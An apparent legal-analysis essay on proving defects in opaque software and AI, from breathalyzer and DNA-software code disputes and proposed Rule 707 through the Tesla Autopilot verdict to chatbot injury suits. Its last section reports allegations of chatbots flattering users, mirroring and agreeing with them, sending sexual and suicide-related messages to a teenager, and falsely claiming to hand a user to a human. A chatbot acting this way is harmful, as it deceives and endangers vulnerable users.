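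The reviewers also discussed a hidden correction for aging fuel cells, which react more slowly and so read too low. The software could raise the fuel-cell reading by up to a quarter of the gap between it and the infrared reading. With an infrared reading of 0.087 and a fuel-cell reading of 0.079, the correction could add 0.002 and push the driver over the limit. The court accepted the correction as scientifically sound. It also accepted a formula that gives extra weight to the end of a breath, which contains the deepest lung air. Draeger had disabled a feature that shuts the machine down after a catastrophic error, but the experts mostly agreed that such an error would make the machine freeze rather than print a false number.

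That left one fault that could produce a wrong report, and the court held the Alcotest reliable. The court would not assume the code was likely to give inaccurate results just because a programmer would find it "complex or prolix", and it declined to impose any programming standard.

The court's conditions were mostly practical. Draeger had to fix the overflow. Until it did, the state had to recalculate every result that involved a third breath, which was possible because the printout showed all six readings correctly. The state also had to recalibrate the machines every six months instead of every year, print the software version on each report and give detailed notice of changes. The court let only Draeger edit the code, partly because the complaints about its style raised concerns about future edits.

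Neither black-box testing nor reading the code caught everything in the Alcotest. Months of black-box evidence did not reveal the overflow, probably because a third breath is needed only when the first two disagree, and samples of a known solution seldom disagree. The two firms that read the code both missed the fuel-cell correction, which Draeger's programmer had to point out.

In 2013 the New Jersey Supreme Court again upheld the machine's reliability after lawyers argued that the state had not made the software changes the court had ordered, according to Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013). In 2018 the court dealt with a calibration failure involving a thermometer, which undermined many results and which nobody could have found in the source code. Critics also objected that the machine remained hard for outsiders to test. According to Seton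 Hall Law's *The Untestable Drunk Driving Test*, New Jersey's contract with Draeger prohibited the state from reverse engineering it.

### Pickett: a result with no right answer to check

In April 2017 two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett nearby and found a revolver and a ski mask along the route he had run. The DNA on the revolver was too poor for ordinary analysis, so the prosecution sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele program linked the DNA to Pickett.

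TrueAllele handles samples in which several people's DNA is mixed or some of it is missing. It calculates a likelihood ratio,

LR = P(data | Pickett contributed) / P(data | an unrelated person contributed instead).

A ratio of 1,000 means that the data would be 1,000 times as probable if the DNA included Pickett's as if it did not. The ratio depends on the program's assumptions about how DNA gets lost, contaminated and copied in the laboratory.

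Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code of TrueAllele, Cybergenetics's DNA software. According to the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the company offered to let an expert inspect the code under supervision and on camera, taking notes by hand, with an automatic $1 million fine for any breach. The prosecution later relaxed some of the terms but kept the fine and wanted the defense to carry $3 million of liability insurance. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of the company, unintentionally gave a good argument against these terms when he said that TrueAllele had about 170,000 lines of code, which would take eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour.

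The defense expert, Nathaniel Adams, wanted to read and run the program and to see its bug reports, change logs and test records. The protective order the defense proposed would have kept everything confidential, excluded anyone with an interest in a competing product, and exposed violators to civil and criminal sanctions.

The appeals court ordered disclosure. It left the wording of the protective order to the trial judge, but called the defense's protections reasonable and said it knew of no case with terms as rigid as the company's. It said judges deciding future requests should consider whether there is a rational basis for producing the code, how specific the request is, how to protect the company's property, and anything unusual about the case.

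Cybergenetics had 36 validation studies, but they did not satisfy the court. Seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin was an author of six and had advised on the other. None examined whether the code correctly carried out the published method. Eighteen courts had already refused to order a review of TrueAllele's code, but this court thought many of them had relied on one another, and called the result a "house of cards".

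The court was impressed by what had happened to FST, a similar program that New York City's medical examiner had used in thousands of prosecutions. After a judge ordered the release of its code, reviewers found that it dropped some DNA data from its calculations without alerting users, which could overstate the case against a defendant. The court's other example, a rival program called STRmix, is weaker. The court conceded that testing, rather than reading the code, first exposed STRmix's errors, and its makers complained in STRmix (2021) that some briefs in the case had described the program incorrectly.

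The court's best argument was that there is no true value to check a likelihood ratio against. A technician can compare a breath test with a blood test. Cybergenetics can mix the DNA of known people and check that TrueAllele gives high ratios for them and low ones for people whose DNA isn't in the mixture. But no laboratory can establish that a reported ratio of a million should have been 10,000, so it makes sense to check the method used to calculate it.

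Both courts wanted experts to examine software to find out whether its results were reliable, and they valued readability only for that purpose. In Chun, poor readability alone was not enough to exclude the results of a machine that performed well. The maker of an opaque pedestrian detector would cite Chun, and the comparison is partly fair, because people can look at pictures and count the detector's mistakes. But the Alcotest measures one quantity, and technicians check it with solutions at 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16 percent. A few pictures cannot cover the conditions on a city street in the same way. The burden of proof also differs, because the prosecution in New Jersey had to prove that the software was reliable, whereas a person injured by a product has to prove that it was defective.

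### A proposed rule for machine-generated evidence

A federal judge applies Rule 702 when an expert testifies, even if the expert used software to reach a conclusion. The rule does not clearly apply when a party offers the software's output without an expert, for instance when a technician who knows nothing about facial recognition runs the program and presents the match in court. In May 2025 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), which drafts changes to the federal rules of evidence, recommended publishing a proposed Rule 707 to cover such output.

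The rule, as printed in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026), applied when a party offered machine-generated evidence without an expert. If Rule 702 would have covered the same evidence from a witness, the judge could admit it only if it met Rule 702's requirements. The rule exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments".

Proposed Rule 707 drew more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Many people disliked the wording. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that the draft did not define "machine", so a computer printout would count. A past chair of the Florida Bar's business law section argued in *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026) that the analogy with experts was wrong because AI output is neither testimony nor human opinion. The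 American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule because AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony, according to its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*.

People also disagreed about whether the proposal addressed a real problem. A witness told the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules in January 2026 that a case-law search had found no attempt to offer a generative AI's conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already using AI evidence this way, especially in criminal cases. The Justice Department, which has a seat on the committee, had cast the only vote against the proposal, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

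In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) rewrote the draft to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of machines. The new version would require notice to the other side and, ordinarily, an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. A judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

Under the note attached to the redraft, if nobody can explain how an AI reached its result, the judge should "in most cases" find that the party offering it has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by showing, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. This approach is close to Chun, except that the judge would start out more suspicious of the result.

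The note concerns a model's output used as proof of something else, such as whose face appears in a video. It would not make an opaque product defective. A lawyer suing over the Tempe crash would use the car's log to show what the software did, not to prove that there was a bicycle in the road, so Rule 707 would probably not apply.

Rule 707 is also unlikely to take effect soon. The committee decided not to seek comments on the redraft and planned an October 2026 symposium on whether the rule was necessary, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are now "inching toward mothballing"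 the project.

### Why the source code is not enough

Adams had good reason to want TrueAllele's code. Its programmers had written their assumptions about DNA into those 170,000 lines, where a patient reader could find and question them. A lawyer who won the same order against the maker of a neural network might learn much less. A working program that runs a language model can have fewer than 1,000 lines. At Perlin's ten lines an hour, an expert could read it in about two and a half weeks of office hours and learn how the computer multiplies the weights, but not why the model recommended a dangerous drug. The model's behavior comes from the weights, which are in a separate file. Reading seven billion weights at one per second would take 222 years, and the reader would understand little more about why the model made that recommendation.

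The code is still useful because it includes the ordinary rules around the network, such as the one that delayed braking in Uber's car. But to investigate a wrong label, an expert needs the weights and a computer to run them on, so a supervised inspection with only handwritten notes, as Cybergenetics proposed, would be almost useless.

This kind of disclosure is riskier for a company, because anyone who copies the file of weights may have most of its product. A judge could let the experts run the model on an isolated computer and take away only the results.

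### What an expert can do with the weights

The expert should begin by obtaining the model exactly as it was on the day of the accident. Companies retrain their models, and a later version may behave differently. One of the groups supporting Pickett objected that the version of TrueAllele used in his case was newer than every validation study. Both sides can confirm they have the same file by computing its hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file.

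With the right version of the model, the expert can replay the accident by giving the model the inputs the product recorded and checking whether it produces the same output. For the Tempe car, this would require the raw sensor data as well as the list of labels in the log. A chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so one replay proves little. The expert would have to run the same conversation perhaps 1,000 times and count the dangerous replies. If the product did not save its inputs, the expert cannot replay the accident, even if the judge orders full access to the model.

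Next, the expert can change one thing at a time. If the model labels the woman a bicycle, the expert could remove the bicycle from the scene, brighten the street, or move her to a crosswalk. If only removing the bicycle changes the label to "pedestrian", the bicycle probably caused the error. The expert doesn't need to understand the weights to do this, but may miss errors that only a combination of conditions causes. For example, a model may work in darkness and with bicycles but fail when both are present. Changing ten yes-or-no conditions one at a time takes 11 runs, including the original, while testing every combination takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Edited scenes can also look unnatural, and a lawyer for the maker will say that the editing caused the failure.

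None of this shows whether the accident was a fluke. For that, the expert has to measure how often the model fails in similar cases. Say it misses 80 of 1,000 people pushing bicycles at night, and 10 of 1,000 people walking without one. If a model misses a proportion p of n cases, the usual 95% margin of error is about

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The model's error rate is therefore 8% (±1.7 percentage points) for people with bicycles and 1% (±0.6) for people without. These figures are invented, but a gap like this would be much better evidence of a design defect than one wrong label. If a competitor's model missed only 2% of the people with bicycles, the expert would also have initial evidence of an alternative design.

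The two sides would then argue about what counts as similar. The maker would want to include well-lit streets, and the injured person's lawyer would want only dark ones. The same argument could arise under the draft note to Rule 707, which would have judges ask whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances "sufficiently similar" to the case.

The remaining option is to look inside the network for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to something a person can name. Suppose h is the list of numbers that one layer produces for a picture. The expert may find a direction v, scaled to length 1, such that v·h is large when the picture contains wheels and small when it doesn't. To test whether the model uses this "wheel" feature, the expert can subtract it,

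h′ = h − (v·h)v,

and let the rest of the network continue from h′. If the label changes from "bicycle" to "pedestrian", the wheel feature apparently helped to cause the mistake.

### Would a judge admit the wheel feature?

In Daubert v. Merrell Dow, the 1993 decision behind the modern Rule 702, the US Supreme Court suggested that judges ask whether a theory can be and has been tested, what its error rate is, whether it has been peer reviewed, and whether specialists generally accept it. No single factor is decisive, so the following assessment of how the wheel feature would fare is only a guess.

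It should do well on testing. The expert can check whether the feature responds to wheels in thousands of new pictures, and opposing experts with the same weights can repeat the subtraction. An expert who has access is more or less required to test, as the ruling on the untested bug in St. John showed.

The method's error rate is harder to establish. An expert can report that the feature responds to 97% of the pictures with wheels and 2% of those without, but those figures only measure how well it detects wheels. The jury would want to know how often the method correctly explains a mistake, and there is usually no independently known explanation to compare its answer with. TrueAllele's likelihood ratios had the same problem. Researchers can partly test the method by training small networks to follow a known rule and counting how often the method finds it, but success there may not carry over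 to a large commercial model.

Peer review supports an expert's general method more than the specific finding. Researchers have published many papers on finding and removing features, but nobody will have peer-reviewed a wheel feature that an expert discovered for a lawsuit. A judge could reasonably accept this, since an engineer's analysis of one broken axle doesn't appear in a journal either.

General acceptance depends on how much the expert claims. Many researchers would accept that subtracting a certain direction changed the label, because they can see it happen, but far fewer would accept that the model "thought she was a bicycle because of the wheels". The same direction might also respond to thin metal tubes, and subtracting it might put the network into a state that no real picture produces. Another method might find a different set of features in the same layer, because current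 techniques explain only part of what a large network does.

So today the narrow finding that the subtraction changed the label could probably meet the standard, but the broad explanation of the crash probably could not. A judge could let the expert describe the experiment but not tell the jury why the model made its mistake, which is roughly the limit the judge set in St. John. Experts who use another AI to name the features, as researchers often do, would also have to show that it names them reliably.

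The wheel feature may be more useful to an expert before the trial than during it. If wheels seem to cause errors, the expert can collect pictures of people with wheelchairs, strollers and shopping carts, and count how many of the people the model misses. The expert can then give the jury the error rates, which remain valid even if the theory about the feature is wrong.

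## Tesla's Autopilot in Benavides: a defect proved without opening the network

The plaintiffs in Benavides v. Tesla won about $243 million over a fatal crash in Florida without relying on experiments of this kind. Their experts used the car's log, its video, the owner's manual and the features of rival cars. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, uses neural networks to recognize objects, but nobody had to explain to the jury how they do it, partly because the car seems to have recognized the objects that mattered.

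### The crash on Card Sound Road

Judge Beth Bloom set out the facts in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). On the night of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S in Key Largo along Card Sound Road, which was two-lane and almost unlit. He had switched on Autopilot, which combined Autosteer, to keep the car in its lane, with a cruise control that kept its distance from the car ahead. The cruise control was limited to 45 mph on this kind of road, so McGee pressed the accelerator and drove at 62.

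Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T intersection with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The Tesla went straight through and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing next to it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

McGee admitted he had not been looking. He agreed that an attentive driver could have seen the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, which is 11 seconds of travel at his speed.

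The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. Its forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking could both work at up to 90 mph, but neither activated. About 66 seconds before the crash, the dashboard had displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while McGee was overriding it. The only later alert was visual and came 1.65 seconds before impact, when Autopilot shut itself off without giving a cause.

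Tesla's software detected a pedestrian in Key Largo, unlike Uber's in the Tempe crash, which never labeled the woman a pedestrian. The dispute in Key Largo was about why the Tesla did nothing.

Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. Tesla asked Judge Bloom to exclude their two main experts and reject all their claims without a trial. In June 2025 she admitted most of the expert testimony and sent two claims to trial, for defective design and failure to warn.

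### Three defects and the evidence for them

The experts were Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who reconstructs accidents, and Mary "Missy" Cummings, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems. They said that Autopilot's design was defective in three ways.

They first objected to the car allowing McGee to use Autopilot on Card Sound Road. The owner's manual said that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads. Card Sound Road, with its cross traffic, sharp curves, cyclists and toll booth, was plainly outside Autosteer's operational design domain, the conditions it was built for. Moore pointed out that the car could have blocked Autopilot there. Its navigation system could identify the class of road, and Tesla already used that information to limit the speed. Tesla also blocked Autosteer when a door was open or a seatbelt was unfastened. One of Tesla's experts admitted that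 the company could have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads.

General Motors did restrict its comparable system, Super Cruise. After investigating an earlier fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, the NTSB had recommended such limits in 2017 to six carmakers, including Tesla, which did not respond.

Cummings also criticized the examples used to train the network. She said that, according to the manual, people labeled barriers for the computer vision system only if they were on or near freeways and highways, so Autopilot was effectively blind on other roads. She could make this argument by reading the manual, without examining the network itself. But it doesn't fit this crash well, because the car did detect the Tahoe.

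The second complaint was about how Tesla checked that drivers were paying attention. The car measured the turning force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. A driver who ignored three warnings got a "strikeout" and lost Autopilot for the rest of the drive. But McGee had discovered that pulling over, shifting into park and shifting back counted as ending the drive. The log recorded 23 strikeouts in the three months he had owned the car, and on average he had Autopilot running again two and a half minutes later. On the night of the crash he already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another.

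Moore said that Tesla should have suspended Autopilot for a week after each strikeout. He argued that McGee would then either have been driving without it that night or have driven more carefully to avoid losing it. Tesla replied that under a different rule the earlier strikeouts would have come at different times, so no one could say whether a suspension would have covered April 25. Bloom found this persuasive but thought it was a question for the jury. Moore's "empirical study" of how drivers react to suspensions consisted of undocumented chats with Tesla owners, but Bloom allowed it as part of his experience. Tesla had since adopted a seven-day suspension, which helped Moore's case.

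Cummings preferred a camera that monitors the driver's face. Tesla objected that a better monitor would have made no difference, because McGee's hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds. The plaintiffs answered that this showed the monitor's flaw, since it had counted him as attentive while he was feeling around on the floor for his phone.

The third alleged defect was that the car detected obstacles but neither warned McGee nor braked. The main evidence for this was a video from the car with the car's detections marked on it. Cummings found a stop sign 61 meters ahead in the video, as well as a pedestrian and a vehicle.

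A rough calculation shows why this mattered. By the measurements in Tesla's reconstruction, the Tahoe was about 42 meters past the stop sign, so the car still had about 103 meters to go. At 62 mph, or 27.7 meters per second, it would cover that distance in 3.7 seconds. A car that brakes hard, at about 8 m/s², stops in

d = v²/2a = 27.7²/16 ≈ 48 meters.

Automatic braking at that moment could therefore have prevented the crash. A warning might also have been enough, but barely. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would have traveled another 42 meters before braking, bringing the total stopping distance to 90 meters. McGee was not in a good position to react quickly.

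Moore thought the braking had probably failed to trigger because of the lighting, the car's speed, the angle of the parked Tahoe and other conditions. He conceded that he had never concluded it should have triggered. Bloom did not think this hurt the design claim, because the plaintiffs' complaint was that Tesla had built a car that would not warn or brake in these conditions.

### Why nobody had to design a better car

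Tesla's best answer on the braking was that none of the leading cars of the 2019 model year could have avoided the crash. Its expert, Ryan Harrington, tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo from that year. Bloom excluded his daytime tests at 25 mph because they were too unlike the crash. But she admitted his nighttime tests, in which he sent cars toward the side of a Tahoe at about 60 mph, although he had left their driver-assistance features off.

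This might well have ended the braking claim in a state that requires a reasonable alternative design, but Florida does not. In Aubin v. Union Carbide (2015), the Florida Supreme Court held that an injured person can prove a design defect with the consumer-expectation test alone. Cummings therefore did not have to say how a better braking system would work. When Tesla's lawyers asked her, she said that was a question for Tesla's engineers.

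Tesla's own publicity was useful evidence of what consumers expected. In 2016 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the radar would make the car brake for anything dense in its path, such as an alien spaceship, even if the cameras could not identify it. A Tesla commercial said the person in the driver's seat was there only "for legal reasons". McGee testified that he thought of Autopilot as a copilot and expected it to stop for a parked car.

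Other evidence of consumer confusion was weaker. Cummings cited a German survey commissioned by Tesla as evidence of a widespread misunderstanding, but only 47 of the 675 drivers surveyed (7%) believed that the car could drive itself. Still, a driver can know that a car doesn't drive itself and expect it to brake for a truck it has detected, as McGee seems to have done.

The consumer-expectation test suits an opaque product because a plaintiff can show how safely the car behaves without examining its neural network. Since the claim rests on that behavior, the network's opacity does not strengthen the claim.

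A plaintiff who doesn't have to show an alternative design still needs an expert. Florida courts require expert testimony to prove a design defect, and Tesla argued that the whole case would fail without testimony from Moore and Cummings. In January 2026, a New York court dismissed a claim over a Tesla touchscreen because the plaintiff had no expert, even though most jurors use touchscreens every day.

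### "Opaque" systems and "beta" software

Cummings could not say exactly what had gone wrong with the braking. Autopilot might have suppressed the emergency brakes, or they might have failed on their own. The plaintiffs' lawyers wrote that Autopilot, the emergency braking and the collision warning were highly interdependent, and that the relationship between them was "opaque" because complex algorithms ran the system. They said this was why she could not blame the crash on Autopilot alone or on any particular combination of failures.

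Tesla argued that the expert could not call the braking defective if she didn't know how the systems interacted. Bloom disagreed, writing that explaining the interaction was "unnecessary" because an expert can reliably say that a product did not perform as a reasonable consumer would have expected. The claim went to the jury without an explanation of the internal cause.

Bloom used the word when summarizing the plaintiffs' brief. She held only that the plaintiffs could go ahead without tracing the failure through the software, much as the judge in St. John v. Toyota let a case continue although nobody had found the bug. She did not find that Autopilot was opaque or count opacity against Tesla.

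The systems may not have been opaque in the sense used here, because Tesla had an explanation. After the trial, Tesla (2025) said that the detections in the video came from a "shadow mode", which collected data for developing future features and had no connection to the brakes or the steering. If that is right, the car did not brake for the Tahoe because engineers had decided that these detections should not control it. An engineer could learn that from a diagram of the system, without examining the weights, but Cummings did not have the information that Tesla had.

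The plaintiffs did once ask for special treatment because AI is complicated, but Bloom still required them to prove a defect. They had also claimed a manufacturing defect, but had no evidence that McGee's car differed from Tesla's intended design. They asked her to postpone her decision because experts had not yet worked out whether mistakes in developing AI count as manufacturing or design defects. She called the argument "specious" and dismissed the claim.

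Bloom excluded Moore's opinion about beta software for a similar reason. Tesla described Autosteer as a beta version, a term programmers use for software that is nearly finished. Moore wrote that by letting McGee drive with beta software, Tesla had allowed him to take "a significant level of personal risk". He did not say what "beta" meant at Tesla, whether other carmakers used the word in the same way, or why beta software would be more dangerous than a finished version. At his deposition he said the opinion "speaks for itself".

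The plaintiffs' lawyers defended the opinion by arguing that Tesla had not fully tested beta software for safety. That could have been a decent argument, but Bloom noticed that they were quoting their own complaint rather than their expert. Cummings could still testify about beta software because Tesla had not challenged her opinion on it. Bloom also excluded Moore's opinion that Tesla trained its customers badly, but she admitted a similar one from Cummings, who had explained what McGee was never taught and how that could have made him overconfident.

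Bloom would probably have excluded an expert opinion that Autopilot was dangerous just because its network was opaque, though nobody offered her one. "Opaque", like "beta", describes the state of software without identifying what it will do wrong. The expert would have to explain how unreadable the network was, how that made this kind of crash more likely, and what alternative the network was being compared with. The first is feasible, because "opaque" has a clearer technical meaning than "beta" had in Moore's report. The second is much harder, because it would take evidence that cars with opaque networks hit more parked vehicles than similar cars with readable ones, and there may be no readable system good enough to compare.

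A more careful expert could say that nobody can predict from the weights which objects the network will miss at an intersection, so Tesla should have prevented Autopilot from operating at intersections until it had tested the system there. This opinion identifies a mechanism and a remedy, and Bloom might well have admitted it. But it supports the first of the three alleged defects, which the plaintiffs could already prove with the owner's manual.

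### The verdict and Tesla's objections

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible for the crash and Tesla 33%. Tesla owed only its share of the compensation. The jurors put Angulo's losses at $70 million, so Tesla's share was $23.1 million. Tesla owed another $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, according to The Law Reporters' *US Judge Upholds $243M Verdict against Tesla in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*. The jury also imposed $200 million in punitive damages on Tesla alone. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs earlier.

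Tesla asked Bloom to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that more than 70 models had driver assistance in 2019 and that only one, the Cadillac CT6, limited it to certain roads. Tesla said the Cadillac was a poor comparison because its system let drivers take their hands off the wheel, so General Motors had to choose the roads carefully. It added that only four cars watched the driver with a camera. Tesla also argued that braking systems of the time reacted to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, and that a car that braked for things outside its lane would sometimes brake for nothing and cause other crashes. It stressed that McGee had his foot on the accelerator the whole time and said no car would have stopped "when the driver was telling it to 'go.'"

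The point about the accelerator is less decisive than it sounds. Both sides agreed that Autopilot stays engaged while the driver presses the pedal by up to 20%, and that McGee had pressed it no further. They disagreed about whether this had switched off the emergency braking. Even if it had, the car could still have sounded a collision warning, since a warning does not counteract the driver's acceleration.

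Tesla's defense of the braking seems strong otherwise. The risk of false alarms is real, and Ford gave much the same reason for the rule in its cruise control. The defense is weaker on the strikeouts. Tesla later introduced a longer suspension, which needed no new sensor and could not make the car brake for obstacles that weren't there. Many other carmakers were equally lax, which is relevant under Florida law, but a product can meet industry standards and still be defective, as Bloom had noted before the trial.

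The difference between these theories could matter on appeal. Tesla argued that it should get a new trial if even one theory that went to the jury lacked sufficient evidence. The plaintiffs may therefore have taken a risk by including the braking claim, their most dramatic, alongside the claim about strikeouts.

Tesla also argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. Both experts had conceded that he might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Bloom answered in the June order that an injury can have more than one cause and that there was evidence that Autopilot had made McGee complacent. The jury's verdict, which assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla, is consistent with that view.

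Finally, Tesla complained that the jurors had heard too much about Musk, other accidents, and its handling of the data from McGee's car, which the plaintiffs called a cover-up. Tesla argued that Bloom had already found it did not withhold or destroy the data in bad faith, and that the accusation served only to anger the jurors. If the accusation did anger them, the cause was Tesla's alleged secrecy about the data rather than the opacity of its model.

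### The appeal

In February 2026 Bloom upheld the verdict. She said that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858), which had apparently not ruled by early December 2026.

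Much of the argument on appeal concerns the $200 million punitive award. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) contends that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, especially since the jury blamed the driver more than Tesla. 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the whole judgment or at least cut the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages. They warned that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. Insurers and NetChoice, a technology trade group, joined the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, which also asks for reversal.

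The three-to-one limit comes from a Florida statute. Tesla also says that the two sides agreed to such a cap before the trial, according to Electrek's *tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over autopilot crash* (2026). Since Tesla's share of the compensation is $42.6 million, the cap would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. In its motion to Bloom, Tesla also argued that the Constitution limits punitive damages to the amount of compensation, which would reduce the total to about $85 million.

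In Tesla v. Banner, Tesla's most useful precedent on this question, a Florida appeals court refused in February 2025 to allow punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. It reasoned that Autopilot was state of the art and that Tesla could not be punished for failing to provide technology that "did not exist". Bloom thought Banner had a thinner record. The plaintiffs in Benavides had evidence that Tesla knew of the danger, that other carmakers had avoided it, and that Tesla could have done so too. Her distinction works well on whether Tesla should have kept Autopilot off unsuitable roads, but less well on braking, where Tesla says no other carmaker had the technology either.

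Few other juries have considered evidence like this, because Tesla usually settles. According to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), Tesla settled a case in September 2026 about a Model S that hit a fire truck in California with Autopilot on, killing the driver. The judge had already ruled that the name "Autopilot" was misleading and had let the plaintiffs pursue a fraudulent misrepresentation claim.

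## Chatbot injury suits: defects described as product features

In the Tesla case, the trained network was one part of a machine that also had brakes, a steering wheel and a driver. A chatbot's trained network writes nearly everything the user reads, yet plaintiffs have mostly avoided having to explain it by describing the defects as product features.

### Garcia: the app and the words

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he started using Character.AI, an app for chatting with artificial characters, in April 2023. He spent months talking to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and in February 2024 he died by suicide moments after exchanging messages with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, which had supplied computing power and, she said, some of the underlying technology.

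In *Order* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss. At that stage she had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the conduct was not directed at Garcia herself. She allowed the claims for product liability, failure to warn, negligence, deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment and wrongful death to proceed.

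The defendants had argued that Character.AI was a service, so product liability law did not apply. Florida follows an older Restatement that does not define "product" but gives examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts elsewhere had refused to treat ideas as products, and one rejected a claim that a video game had inspired a stabbing. But courts distinguish ideas from the thing that delivers them, and a Florida judge had held that Lyft's app was a product in a suit by a man who claimed it had distracted the driver who hit him.

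Garcia objected to sexual messages and remarks about suicide. She also objected that the app did not check users' ages, did not let them report problems or exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged design defects, and that the app was therefore a product as far as the claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

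*From Code to Courtroom*, by Berbari and Laws, goes slightly too far in concluding from this that allegations about the characters' remarks could not survive. Conway kept those allegations out of the product claim, but she let Garcia sue for negligence based on a Florida statute about sexual conduct online, and that claim depended on the messages themselves.

The line between the app and its words is also less clear than it looks. Ordinary code can produce one of the mannerisms, a row of dots that made a character appear to be typing, but others, such as stutters and "Uhm", are words in the output. A language model usually picks up such verbal habits from its training and instructions, not from a line of code for stuttering. Conway described the characters as "programmed" to behave this way and did not ask where the habit was stored. In effect, she treated a general tendency of the model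 as a design feature and a particular sentence as content.

According to *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026), Conway also let Garcia sue Google as the maker of a defective component. The alleged defect was the language model's humanlike character. So a claim that the model itself was defective was allowed to proceed, but Garcia based it on how the model behaves, not on anyone's inability to explain it.

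Foreseeability posed little difficulty, although Bathaee considered it an obstacle for people injured by opaque models. Google's employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's text. Conway held that releasing the app created a foreseeable risk, without requiring that anyone had foreseen a particular message.

In July 2025 Conway refused to let the defendants appeal early, and in January 2026 Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle before the case reached a jury, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Her ruling on "product" is therefore one trial judge's view of Florida law, based on unproven allegations.

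### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

By then, similar suits against OpenAI were accumulating in California. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate twelve of them as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the petition, but it was opposed by Matthew Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam had died by suicide.

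In a memorandum filed with the Superior Court of California, the plaintiffs who asked for coordination listed the features of ChatGPT they considered dangerous. They said it stored intimate details about users in its memory, and that it could take the place of other people because it imitated human empathy, kept conversations going and was available at any hour. They also listed its "heightened sycophancy", meaning that it mirrored users' emotions and agreed with them. The plaintiffs said these features made people dependent on the chatbot and reinforced delusions and suicidal thoughts.

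Zane Shamblin died at 23 after a four-hour conversation with ChatGPT. His parents' complaint challenged such features under both of the usual tests, consumer expectation and risk-utility, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). As safer alternatives, they proposed that ChatGPT end conversations about self-harm and do more to get help in a crisis, and that OpenAI adopt safeguards already in use elsewhere. They also alleged that ChatGPT had falsely told their son it was handing him over to a human. An engineer can check this allegation by finding out whether the software was connected to any human helpers.

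The Raines said that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If so, the product already contained an alternative design for handling those conversations.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that he had shown risk factors for years before his death and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. This is a substantial point about causation, but the directions to seek help may also support his parents' case. They can argue that the software detected the danger more than 100 times and continued the conversation, much as McGee's Tesla detected the Tahoe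 and kept driving.

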